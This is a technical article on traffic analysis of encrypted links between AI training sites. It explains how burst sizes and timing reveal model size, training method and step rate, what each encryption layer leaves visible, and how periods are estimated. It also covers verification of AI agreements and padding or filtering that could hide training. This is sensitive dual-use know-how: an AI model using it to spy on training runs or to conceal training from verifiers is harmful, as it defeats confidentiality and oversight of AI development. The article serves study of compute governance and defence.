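# Inferring model size, architecture and training progress from encrypted synchronization traffic

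## What training sites send to each other

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips, and some now spread a single training run over several data centers. The sites hold copies of the same model, or different parts of it, and exchange updates over long-distance links. Encryption hides the updates' contents but does far less to hide how many bytes pass and when. Traffic analysis means drawing inferences from the size, timing and direction of messages without reading them. An observer, meaning a party that sees the encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or alter it, might use traffic analysis to estimate the model's size, how often the sites synchronize, how fast training advances, and when it begins and ends.

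Nobody appears to have published such a measurement on an encrypted link between two sites training a large language model. Expectations about the traffic are therefore based on how training works, on simulations, and on measurements inside single data centers.

### One step across two sites

A large language model predicts text by passing it through a series of layers, each of which performs a calculation on the previous layer's output. These calculations depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by its parameter count. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of training data and measure how wrong its predictions are. They then calculate a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast and in which direction the error would change if that parameter increased slightly.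 An optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into corrections, shifts the parameters so that the error tends to fall. A large run takes many thousands of steps.

In data-parallel training, each site holds a copy of the whole model and works on different data. Suppose two sites begin a step with identical copies and each processes half of the batch. Their gradients differ because their data differ, so the copies would drift apart if each site applied only its own gradient. Instead, the sites exchange gradients, average them and apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical for the next batch. Any delay in this cycle wastes computing time because, as Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a bottleneck at any point leaves the rest of the chips idle.

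Synchronization is any exchange that brings the copies of the model into agreement. In plain data-parallel training, it happens at every step and involves a lot of data, because the gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. At two bytes per entry, a model with 10 billion parameters produces a 20-gigabyte gradient at each step. The size hardly varies between steps, because the gradient has the same number of entries whether the batch contains poetry or computer code. Packet headers and resent packets cause small differences. The timing is also fairly regular, as long as each step involves about the same amount of arithmetic.

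Sites usually do this averaging with an all-reduce, an operation that sums or averages lists of numbers from all sites and gives every site the result. A common version arranges the sites in a ring, and each site cuts its list into as many pieces as there are sites. The pieces travel around the ring once to collect every site's numbers, and then the totals travel around until every site has all of them. Each site sends as much as it receives. With two sites, each sends about one full gradient per step. With more sites, the amount each sends grows but stays below two full gradients.

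This is a heavy load for a long-distance link. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) simulated how much bandwidth data-parallel training would need for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. They found that it would need 100 gigabits per second for a model with 1 billion parameters, 200 for 10 billion and 300 for 100 billion.

### Splitting the model instead of the data

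Pipeline-parallel training produces different traffic because each site holds only some of the model's layers. The system divides each batch into micro-batches so that a site with later layers can process one while a site with earlier layers starts the next. For each micro-batch, the earlier site sends its intermediate results forward, and the later site sends back gradients for those results after computing the error. The size of each transfer depends on the amount of text in the micro-batch and the model's width where it is split between the sites, not on the total parameter count.

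Pipeline parallelism produces a series of small, equal transfers within each step. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to diagnose faults on a commercial training platform whose customers did not disclose how they had set up their jobs. It works from flow records, which list each connection's endpoints, start, duration and byte count. In these records, flows between chips in neighboring pipeline stages were small and all of one size. The data-parallel exchange came at the end of each step, and its much larger volume was split into flows of several sizes.

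These observations come from the network inside a data center, where the monitoring equipment could distinguish the traffic of different pairs of chips. A long-distance encrypted link may combine the traffic of thousands of chips into a single stream, which could hide the differences between individual flows.

Large runs usually divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations among chips, moves so much data that it is typically confined to one machine, according to Jiang and colleagues. An observer between sites would then see only the outermost layer of this division, which is data parallelism or a variant of it in the multi-site runs that developers have described.

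### Synchronizing less often

Local-update training reduces the load on the link by letting each site take many steps on its own between synchronizations. The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site takes a fixed number of steps, written H, with an ordinary optimizer. It then subtracts its current parameters from those it held after the last synchronization to get the outer gradient. An all-reduce averages the outer gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average to the old shared parameters. All sites continue training from the updated parameters.

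An outer gradient has one entry per parameter, like an ordinary gradient. A DiLoCo synchronization is therefore as large as a data-parallel one at the same numerical precision, and DiLoCo reduces traffic only by synchronizing less often. Traffic on the link should show long quiet stretches, each followed by a burst the size of the model. Douillard and colleagues tested H at 30 and 100. With steps of one to five seconds, a range Google researchers used in later simulations, the sites would synchronize at intervals of between 30 seconds and a little over eight minutes.

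Operators cannot freely lengthen the interval between synchronizations. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), for the same amount of computation, the quality of the finished model falls as the number of sites or local steps rises. This effect may be weaker in larger models. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues with models of up to 4 billion parameters, training with 100 local steps between synchronizations (H = 100) did slightly worse than data-parallel training on the smallest models but improved faster as the models grew.

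Streaming DiLoCo, the method their paper introduces, spreads out the burst by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizing them at different times. Each fragment still waits H steps between synchronizations. If H is 100 and there are two fragments, one synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. In a 24-layer model, this cuts the peak load to an eighth. The sites also keep computing while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Delays of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2%, although the researchers advise a delay of at most five steps.

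The third change is to numerical precision: Streaming DiLoCo sends each entry of the outer gradient in 4 bits, and the researchers found no loss of quality from this. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text) moved 441 terabytes between sites with data-parallel training and 1.10 terabytes with Streaming DiLoCo. The synchronization interval accounts for a factor of 100 in that 400-fold reduction, and the shorter numbers account for the remaining factor of 4. In the bandwidth simulation, 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough for models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters.

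Streaming DiLoCo reduces traffic, but its schedule is fixed before training starts, so the fragments should still follow one another at predictable intervals. In a footnote, Douillard and colleagues mention an extreme alternative, which they did not test, in which sites would send a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters.

### Looser schedules

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a method in which each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace instead of in step with the others. A synchronizer collects a fragment of the model from the learners that have reported in, merges the versions and sends the result back. In the team's experiments, the model has 24 fragments and each is synchronized once every 24 steps, so one fragment leaves and another arrives at every step, with two in transit at any time. On a link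 with little spare capacity, there could be almost no gap between transfers.

The team deliberately evened out the traffic by packing smaller blocks of parameters into fragments of similar size, which left the model's quality about the same. If fragments follow the model's layers instead, a model with too few layers sends nothing at some steps and a great deal at others. In the models whose fragments the paper compares, the embedding layer, which turns pieces of text into numbers, still has its own fragment, which is significantly larger than the others. One transfer in every 24 might therefore stand out, which would reveal the length of the cycle. This is inferred from the design, and nobody seems to have checked it by measuring traffic on a link.

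The direction of the traffic depends on the location of the synchronizer, which consists of one shard per learner and runs on ordinary processors. If each shard is next to its learner, the long-distance traffic is an all-reduce of one fragment among the shards, as the paper's bandwidth simulation assumes. If the whole synchronizer is in one place, traffic runs between that hub and every other site. Each learner also sends the synchronizer a progress message at every step, which is much smaller than a fragment. When a learner returns after a long failure, another learner sends it a full copy of the model and optimizer state, which together contain about three times as many values as the model has parameters. An observer could easily misidentify this transfer.

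For a model with 2 billion parameters, the team found that sending outer gradients in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the error by 0.09%. The increase was 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit. Four bits looks like the practical minimum for this family of methods at present, though the team suggests that more advanced compression could do better.

Other work makes the timing or content of synchronizations less uniform. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement among all sites with approximate mixing and overlaps part of the exchange with computation. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) lets a scheduler move each synchronization when training competes with other work for the same machines. An observer who expects regular synchronizations could misjudge a run that uses either method.

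### Multi-site runs and the links built for them

Google has trained at least two of its leading models across data centers with synchronous data parallelism, the older, higher-traffic method. *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report, states that Google trained Gemini Ultra in multiple data centers on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google split the model within each superpod, a large block of tightly connected chips, and used synchronous data parallelism across superpods. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Google also used synchronous data parallelism for Gemini 2.5, on several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. Synchronous training implies that pods exchange data at every step. However, "multiple data centers" can mean neighboring buildings or distant cities, so neither run is a clear case of training over long-distance links.

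*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes an experimental run that trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains of the United States. The accompanying announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the bandwidth as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each synchronization took no longer than one computing step, so the chips did not have to wait.

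The announcement also reports that training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper gives a slowdown of more than 10 to 20 times for data-parallel training, but calls the comparison somewhat contrived because a serious data-parallel run would have reserved more bandwidth in advance. The announcement also compares 198 gigabits per second with 0.84. These figures come from simulation and match the paper's values for a model with 5 billion parameters at eight sites, with one-second steps and 4-bit messages.

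Groups without their own large data centers have also used local-update training. Douillard and colleagues cite a DiLoCo run that reached 10 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites a 2026 paper on Covenant-72B, whose title describes a 72-billion-parameter model and "trustless peers over-the-internet".

Microsoft has said the most about network links meant for training. It has connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta through a dedicated optical network, the AI WAN, which it intends to extend to more sites. Microsoft says the network lets sites in different states train new models together. Its accounts of the fiber differ slightly. *Infinite scale* (2025) counts more than 120,000 new fiber miles in a year, while *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some repurposed. Neither document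 states the capacity between the sites or names a model trained across them.

GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance between the two sites at roughly 700 miles. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* presents them as an experiment to prove that two campuses can operate as one machine. This is the outlet's interpretation and should not count as evidence that a particular model was trained this way.

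Google Cloud says that its Virgo Network can join more than one million TPUs at multiple sites into one training cluster. This claim describes the equipment's capacity and doesn't report an actual training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a 2025 feasibility study by Sevilla and Troynikov that gives a larger, hypothetical example with 23 data centers, 4,800 kilometers of fiber and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts.

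### Traffic shape by training method

The traffic patterns below follow from each method's design and are not measurements on long-distance links. They assume that the link carries little besides one training run. Microsoft describes its network as serving a mix of workloads, and an observer of such a link would see their combined traffic.

| Method | Burst size | Spacing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
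| Data-parallel | One number per parameter, or up to nearly twice that with many sites | Every step | Both ways, in equal amounts |
| Pipeline-parallel | Small transfers of equal size | Many within each step | Intermediate results forward, gradients back, between neighboring stages |
| DiLoCo | Same count of numbers as data-parallel | Every H steps (30 or 100 in tests) | Both ways, in equal amounts |
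| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment of three layers, at 4 bits per parameter | Several times in every H steps, on a fixed schedule | Both ways, in equal amounts |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One of 24 fragments, similar in size except for a larger embedding fragment | About every step, with some drift | Among synchronizer shards, or to and from a hub |

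## What encryption hides and what an observer still sees

Data crosses a network wrapped in several layers. The sending machine divides it into packets and gives each packet a header with the addresses of the sender and receiver. On an Ethernet link, each packet travels inside a frame with its own header. A long-distance optical system then loads the frames into a continuous light signal. An operator can encrypt at any of these layers, which protects what lies inside that layer but leaves the headers outside it readable.

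### Application encryption

TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, encrypts data before the machine puts it into packets. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) describes its purpose as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. An observer can still read the packet headers, which contain the addresses of both machines and the port numbers that identify the program at each end, and can see the size and time of every packet. TLS also splits the data into records of up to 16 kilobytes and puts an unencrypted length in front of each one.

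Ford's *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future*, a draft written while engineers were still designing TLS 1.3, found that the new version offered little protection against analysis of lengths and timings, although it allowed padding. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes a later extension that encrypts the opening message of a connection. This hides details of the setup but not the volume of data that follows.

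If every pair of machines in a training run had its own TLS connection, an observer could count the connections and measure the traffic on each. This would be enough to compile the kind of flow records that Jiang and colleagues used to distinguish pipeline-parallel from data-parallel traffic.

### IPsec tunnels

IPsec encrypts whole packets, or everything in them after the address header. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) specifies its encryption format. Transport mode leaves the original address header in place but hides the port numbers. In tunnel mode, a gateway at the edge of one site encrypts the entire packet, including its header, and adds a new header addressed to the gateway at the other site. An observer can see that the two gateways are exchanging packets, but not which machines behind them are communicating.

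Two fields at the front of each packet remain unencrypted. The first identifies the security association, a one-way connection with its own key. The second is a sequence number, which starts at 1 and rises by one with every packet. An observer who catches only some of the packets can use the sequence numbers to work out how many packets passed in between.

The visible counter has 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion packets. On a full 100-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets, it runs out in just under nine minutes. By default, the gateways must set up a new association with a new key before then, unless they use the 64-bit version of the counter, whose upper half is usually not transmitted. Frequent key changes are therefore another rough sign of heavy traffic.

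Encryption barely changes packet sizes. ESP adds its own fields and up to 255 bytes of padding, mostly to fit the cipher's block size. The sender needs a separate padding option to hide the true lengths and dummy packets to hide the absence of traffic.

According to Kent, gateways can conceal traffic patterns only if they hide the true endpoints and enough traffic flows between the gateways to mask individual subscribers' flows. A link between training sites can meet the first condition but fail the second, because a single run may account for most of the traffic.

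### MACsec on Ethernet links

MACsec, an IEEE standard first published in 2006, encrypts the contents of Ethernet frames (IEEE, *MAC Security (MACsec)*). It adds only the bytes needed for encryption and integrity checks and sends each frame with minimal delay, so an observer can still correlate the pattern of frame sizes, timing and frequency with the activity behind it, as Seaman (2020) points out in *MAC Privacy protection*, draft text for an amendment to the standard. Seaman also warns that the observer can read the Ethernet addresses and that the amount of data alone can be informative.

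The addresses that MACsec leaves visible may reveal little in practice. When MACsec runs between two routers, every frame on the link can carry the same pair of addresses, and the training machines' own addresses are encrypted. The observer then sees about as much as with an IPsec tunnel. MACsec also puts an unencrypted packet number in each frame, so the observer can count missed frames here too.

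MACsec protects traffic over one hop, the stretch between two devices that hold the keys. A hop can extend across a carrier's network if the operator uses encryption devices designed for this. Otherwise, each device along the way decrypts and re-encrypts each frame, and anyone who controls one of these devices can read the protected data.

In a 2019 proposal for traffic protection in MACsec, Fedyk wrote that frame sizes and intervals reveal the most when traffic follows known patterns. Training traffic follows such patterns unusually closely. The amendment that followed in 2023, summarized in IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection*, lets a device pack frames and padding into larger frames that hide the original sizes and addresses, which MACsec otherwise leaves visible.

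### Encryption of the optical signal

Long-distance fiber commonly uses the optical transport network (OTN), a family of standards from the telecommunications body ITU-T. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) explains these standards, but the binding rules are in separate recommendations. OTN sends fixed-length frames with no gaps between them. At the level designed for 100-gigabit Ethernet, a frame contains 16,320 bytes and lasts 1.168 microseconds, and the line runs at about 111.8 gigabits per second. This rate may deviate by only 20 parts per million and stays the same whether the sites are synchronizing or idle.

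A continuous signal does not by itself hide the traffic load. OTN scrambles its bits to help the receiver keep time, but the scrambling pattern is public. An observer with a suitable receiver can undo it, extract the Ethernet frames and discard the filler between them. If MACsec or IPsec protects those frames, their contents remain secret, but the observer can still see their sizes and timing.

Encrypting the payload of the optical frame closes this gap. ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes an optional scheme called FlexOsec, which encrypts the payload area with a 256-bit key but leaves the alignment markers and management fields unencrypted. According to the 2025 paper, the management fields in this type of frame include the payload type, status reports and identifiers for the two ends of the connection. Other fields compensate for small clock differences between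 the client signal and the optical frame.

Nothing in these fields appears to show how busy the client is, so real data and filler should look the same on the fiber. This is inferred from the frame design and has not been confirmed by a test. Kent, in the IPsec standard, likens sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate to what link encryption provides at the lowest layers.

The observer still learns the line's capacity and whether the connection is up. If an operator lights an extra wavelength when a run begins or turns one off when it ends, the observer can see the change even though the payload is encrypted. The protection also ends at the optical terminal, so an observer on the short cable between the terminal and the site's router sees ordinary Ethernet frames with only the protection that other layers give them.

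The table assumes that the operator has not turned on any padding or dummy traffic.

| Encryption | Addresses visible | Traffic quantities visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Both machines and their ports | Size and time of each packet and record, by connection | Application data |
| IPsec, transport mode | Both machines | Size, time and sequence number of each packet | Ports and data |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | The two gateways | Size, time and sequence number of each packet, by security association | Machines, ports, individual connections and data |
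| MACsec | The Ethernet devices at each end | Size, time and number of each frame | Machines behind routers, ports, individual connections and data |
| FlexOsec on optical frames | Identifiers for the ends of the optical connection | Line rate and connection status | Sizes, times and volume of the client's traffic |

### Thousands of flows in one tunnel

A tunnel hides the individual connections between sites, so an observer outside the gateway can only count the bytes sent in each direction over time. If 1,000 chips at each site exchange equal shares of the 10-billion-parameter model's 20-gigabyte gradient, a monitor inside the data center could see 1,000 connections carrying 20 megabytes each. Outside the gateway, all of those packets have the same two addresses, and the byte count would rise by 20 gigabytes in 0.4 seconds on a fully used 400-gigabit link.

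The merged count does not show how many chips took part, which ones exchanged data, or how large each transfer was. It also removes the differences between individual flows that Jiang and colleagues relied on. If two training jobs synchronize at the same time, their bytes add up to a single burst. A chip that finishes late stretches the end of the burst, but an observer cannot tell from the count that the chip is the cause.

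Merging connections into one tunnel is much less of an obstacle for an observer who wants to estimate the model's size, because the observer needs only the total traffic, which can be measured at the tunnel. Separate connections could even be harder to use, because the observer would have to find all of them and decide which belonged to the same run.

Packet sizes may give an observer a rough hint of how many messages were sent, because large transfers mostly fill packets to the maximum size and the last packet of a message is usually shorter. However, acknowledgments and control messages are also short, which would make a count based on short packets unreliable.

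Attacks that depend on knowing who communicates with whom work less well. *Network Structures as an Attack Surface* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) examines federated learning, in which organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. One of its attacks counts the messages between each pair of participants and groups participants with similar patterns to infer which ones hold similar data. The paper reports a success rate of 84.1% when the attacker knows the whole network.

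This figure is weak evidence even in its own setting. The attack succeeds if the largest group contains at least 30% of the participants, which is always true when there are three or fewer groups. The attack also targets the distribution of training data, which has no direct bearing on model size. A tunnel between two sites would reduce the table of message counts to one number for each direction.

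Operators sometimes undo the merging by splitting a gateway's traffic among parallel security associations, which an observer can tell apart by their unencrypted labels. If training has one association and storage another, the observer gets a record of the training traffic alone. MACsec poses a similar risk, since a device can use several secure channels for frames of different priority. Spreading all traffic evenly across the associations or channels avoids this, although an observer who sees all of them can still add up their traffic.

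### Where the observer sits

*Metadata privacy and obliviousness in distributed learning via a bulletin board* (Purim, Oliveira and de Souza, 2026) describes several kinds of passive observer. One watches a relay or server that messages pass through. Another, such as an internet provider, watches the traffic that enters or leaves a participant. A third is a participant that records what it receives. Any of these observers may pool their observations. On links between training sites, they differ in practice mainly in how finely they can measure time and how much unrelated traffic they see.

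A fiber tap gives the finest timing. A 1,500-byte packet takes 120 nanoseconds to pass at 100 gigabits per second, and a tap can in principle record each one. An observer needs far less precision to make inferences about training, because steps typically last seconds. The observer could total the bytes in each millisecond and store a thousand numbers per second instead of capturing 12.5 gigabytes. The distance between the sites hardly affects the timing, because fiber delays each packet by almost the same amount and so preserves the gaps between bursts.

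An observer who taps the fiber will mainly have difficulty reading the signal. One fiber can carry many wavelengths, and if the operator spreads its traffic over several of them, a receiver tuned to one captures only part of it. The observer may also need equipment that matches the operator's, because ITU-T notes that makers of equipment for rates above 100 gigabits per second often used their own error-correction codes, though standardized alternatives now exist. Once the signal is readable, the observer can separate any connections that the encryption leaves distinct. If the operator has the wavelength to itself, any traffic recorded alongside the synchronization traffic also belongs to the operator.

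A carrier's view depends on the service it sells. If it provides a wavelength, its equipment handles optical frames, and FlexOsec can hide the load from it. If it provides an Ethernet connection, it must read the frames' addresses to deliver them, and it also sees their sizes and times. An internet provider or an exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, sees the packet headers. These parties handle many customers' traffic, but they can pick out the traffic between two sites by the gateway addresses or physical port.

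Carrier equipment can copy every packet to a monitoring port, with timing about as fine as a tap's. Routine flow records are much coarser. A tunnel can stay open for months, so routers close its record and start a new one at a time limit the operator sets, commonly between one minute and half an hour. Each record gives the total bytes for its period but doesn't show bursts within it.

Many routers also sample traffic by copying the beginning of one packet in several thousand. IPsec's sequence numbers, which keep a running count of packets, let an observer recover much of the precision lost to sampling. At a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000, a full 100-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets yields about 830 samples per second. Each sample includes the count, so the observer can reconstruct the number of packets sent every few milliseconds and use typical packet sizes from the samples to estimate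 bytes. This method follows from the standard's design, and it would work less well if traffic were spread over many security associations.

A compromised router is more dangerous inside the encryption boundary than outside it. In the data-center layout described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), outside traffic enters through a wide-area router. Equipment further in removes the TLS encryption, and the internal network carries the decrypted traffic to the computing machines. An attacker who controls a router on the internal network can distinguish individual connections and may be able to read their contents, which goes beyond traffic analysis. From a router outside the boundary, the attacker sees only what a carrier would.

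Someone who breaks into a monitoring system gets the measurements it already collects, usually flow records and byte counters from many devices. The timing is coarse, but the system may have kept months of history, which could reveal training runs that have already finished. A fiber tap only records traffic sent after it is installed. Labels in the monitoring system may also show which link or customer each counter belongs to.

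Byte counters provide the least detail. A router counts every byte that passes through a port, and the monitoring system reads the total at regular intervals, often every five minutes. The count is accurate, but a single port counter does not separate connections, so training, storage and all other traffic are combined in one total. Suppose a training run sends a 20-gigabyte burst every 100 seconds. Each five-minute reading would include three bursts and show an average of 1.6 gigabits per second, so the graph would show a steady flow with no sign of synchronization. A counter read every second would show the bursts.

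### Other traffic on the link

Storage, checkpoints and inference add bytes that an observer could mistake for synchronization. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state, from which training can resume after a failure. At three values per parameter and four bytes per value, a checkpoint for a 10-billion-parameter model occupies 120 gigabytes, six times the size of the 20-gigabyte gradient. A checkpoint sent to another site travels in one direction, while synchronization between two equal sites sends similar amounts both ways, so an observer should be able to tell them apart unless they overlap.

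Copying training text between sites adds little traffic. At roughly four bytes per token, the 25 billion tokens in Douillard and colleagues' example come to about 100 gigabytes. That is about 0.02% of what data-parallel training exchanged in the example and about 9% of what Streaming DiLoCo exchanged. Images and video take up much more space and could exceed the synchronization traffic of either method.

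Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, produces traffic that varies with user demand. Text requests are small, and their number tends to rise and fall over the day. Copying a model to the site that will serve it is easier to mistake for training synchronization, because it moves one full set of parameters. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, a training site may repeatedly send new parameters to an inference site. These transfers would be regular and as large as the model, but mostly one-way. An observer who mistook them for data-parallel synchronization would still be right that training was under way.

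Steady background traffic does little to hide bursts because an observer can subtract its average level. Fluctuations hide more, but if other traffic varies by a gigabyte from one burst to the next, the observer can still detect a 20-gigabyte burst and estimate its size to within about 5%. If Streaming DiLoCo sent the same 10-billion-parameter model in eight fragments at 4 bits per parameter, each transfer would be about 0.6 gigabytes. A one-gigabyte fluctuation could hide any one of these transfers, although the observer could average out the noise over many of them if they repeated on a fixed schedule.

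### Traffic measurement for verification

Researchers who study how governments could verify limits on AI have considered related measurements, which might let an inspector recognize training without reading the model or its data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that communication between chips in a server could indicate the server's activity and the type of parallelism, and rates the idea's feasibility as medium. It also notes that inference benefits from the same parallelism, and that a state that controls all the computing could break a large job into smaller, innocent-looking ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps on network cards and switches that log random samples of the data, but warns that encryption between accelerators could interfere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted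 Processors* would place its device after the point where TLS ends, which gives it readable data but requires the operator's cooperation and physical monitoring of the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) measures electricity instead. In its model, training adds a regular rhythm to a facility's power draw that inference lacks, at 0.9 cycles per second in one illustration. Power equipment that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm can remove the signal, much as a constant-rate link could hide synchronization. A verifier who relies on passive measurement would therefore also need a way to rule out such concealment.

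## Finding the synchronization interval and the step rate

An observer who can count the bytes on a link can look for periodic bursts of traffic. In plain data-parallel training, the time between bursts is the step time, and its inverse is the step rate. In local-update training, the time between bursts is the synchronization interval.

Simulations of training inside data centers suggest that the traffic has a strong rhythm. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) attributes it to exchanges at fixed intervals over the same paths, in flows of equal size. The traffic is so repetitive that skipping the stable stretches could make a simulation of a GPT-style model 120 times faster, with an average error of 1% in the time each flow takes. *HyGra* (2026), which presents another simulator, describes a similar cycle of unsettled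 phases, such as bursts, and steady ones in the bandwidth used between machines.

### From byte counts to a period

In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, two sites each send a 20-gigabyte gradient at every step. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and the link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. The observer divides time into 0.1-second bins and adds up the bytes in each. A full link carries 5 gigabytes per bin, so the burst fills four bins and the next 96 contain only background traffic.

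The observer then marks the bursts. A simple way is to set a threshold halfway between the traffic in a typical quiet bin and a typical busy one, and treat any stretch above it as a burst. The observer also joins stretches less than, say, half a second apart, so that a brief pause doesn't split one burst into two. The observer records when each burst starts, not when it ends, because a single late chip can delay the end.

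Subtracting each burst's start time from the next gives a list of intervals. Their median is a good first estimate of the period, since a few missed or false bursts hardly change it. If the period is 10 seconds, a missed burst produces an interval of about 20 seconds, and a false one splits a 10-second interval in two.

Autocorrelation offers a check that does not depend on the threshold. It measures how closely the byte counts match a copy of themselves shifted by k bins:

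r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the number of bytes in bin t and m is the average over all bins. The sum in the numerator covers every pair of bins that are k apart. With no shift, r is 1. When the shifted bursts line up with the original ones, r is high, and when they fall in the gaps, r is slightly negative. In the example, r should peak at shifts of 100, 200 and 300 bins, or 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

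The periodogram tests frequencies instead of shifts. For n bins and a frequency f in cycles per bin, it is

I(f) = (1/n) × [(Σ (x_t − m) cos 2πft)² + (Σ (x_t − m) sin 2πft)²]

If the traffic rises and falls at frequency f, the terms in at least one of the sums reinforce each other, while at other frequencies they mostly cancel. Bursts that repeat every ten seconds give a peak at 0.01 cycles per bin, or 0.1 cycles per second. They also give peaks at 0.2, 0.3 and so on cycles per second, because a short burst followed by a long silence is very different from a smooth wave. The spacing between these peaks is a better guide to the step rate than the tallest peak.

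Peaks at very low frequencies may be spurious. *Significance of log-periodic signatures in cumulative noise* shows that when each value of a quantity is the previous value plus a random change, the expected power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f². Tall peaks therefore appear at low frequencies by chance. Background traffic that drifts over several hours could produce such a peak, which an observer might mistake for a long synchronization interval. A real interval should also be visible in the list of burst starts.

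### Change-point detection

The methods above assume a constant period. Change-point detection looks for points where a series begins to behave differently. An observer can apply it to the byte counts to find when bursts start and end, or to the list of intervals to find when the period changed.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a widely used version. The algorithm tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm calculates how well each candidate run would have predicted it. It then updates the probabilities, allowing each run either to grow by one or to end and reset to zero. The user sets the chance of ending in advance by choosing a hazard function. If changes are equally likely at any time and occur once every 250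 observations on average, the hazard is always 1/250. Adams and MacKay used this value for oil-well measurements and daily stock returns.

Suppose an observer has seen a long series of intervals averaging 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and the next one lasts 12 seconds. Assume that the rhythm has a 1/250 chance of changing at each interval, that a change leaves the standard deviation the same, and that the new average is equally likely to be anywhere up to 100 seconds. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 13% that the rhythm has changed, so an isolated delay is still the more likely explanation. If the following interval also lasts 12 seconds, the probability rises above 99%.

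The drawback of this speed is that the result depends on the hazard and on the assumed spread of ordinary delays. If step times vary more than assumed, they will cause false alarms. The observer can remove many of these by comparing the average interval before and after each supposed change and discarding the changes where the difference is small.

Cumulative-sum methods don't use a hazard function. They add up deviations from the expected average and report a change when the total grows too large. Older online versions usually require the user to choose a window or an expected size of change. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm that gives the same result as running a detector for every window or every size of change at once. Its expected computation per observation grows only with the logarithm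 of the number of observations. The algorithm suits an observer who doesn't know in advance whether an operator will lengthen the interval by 2% or double it.

### How precise the estimated period is

The precision depends on whether a delay in one step also delays all the later ones.

Imagine first that bursts follow a fixed timetable. Burst i starts at t_i = t_0 + iP + e_i, where P is the true period and e_i is a random error with standard deviation s. A late burst has no effect on the next one. The observer plots the start times against the burst numbers and fits a straight line, whose slope is the estimated period. For N bursts numbered from 0 to N − 1, the least-squares slope is

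P_est = 12 Σ t_i (i − (N − 1)/2) / (N³ − N)

Each start time has a weight proportional to its distance from the middle of the record. The squares of those distances add up to (N³ − N)/12, so the standard error of the slope is

σ_P = s × √(12 / (N³ − N)) ≈ s × √12 / N^1.5

Deeg derived this formula in *Period, epoch and prediction errors of ephemeris from continuous sets* (2015) for astronomers who time eclipses and planetary transits, and confirmed it with 100,000 simulated records at each of several lengths between 3 and 1,000 timings. The error shrinks quickly because a longer record averages out more errors and spreads the remaining ones over more cycles.

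If delays carry forward, each burst starts one period after the previous burst actually started, plus a new random delay: t_{i+1} = t_i + P + d_i. Here s is the standard deviation of the interval lengths. After N cycles, the observer divides the elapsed time by N. The elapsed time contains the sum of N independent delays, which has a standard deviation of s × √N, so the error of the estimated period is

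σ_P = s × √N / N = s / √N

For a 10-second period, s = 0.5 seconds and 360 cycles (one hour), the timetable formula gives an error of about 0.00025 seconds. The formula for accumulating delays gives 0.026 seconds, about 100 times as much, and this ratio grows with longer observation.

| Observation time | Cycles | Error if bursts keep to a timetable | Error if delays accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
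| 10 minutes | 60 | 0.0037 s | 0.065 s |
| 1 hour | 360 | 0.00025 s | 0.026 s |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 0.000002 s | 0.0054 s |

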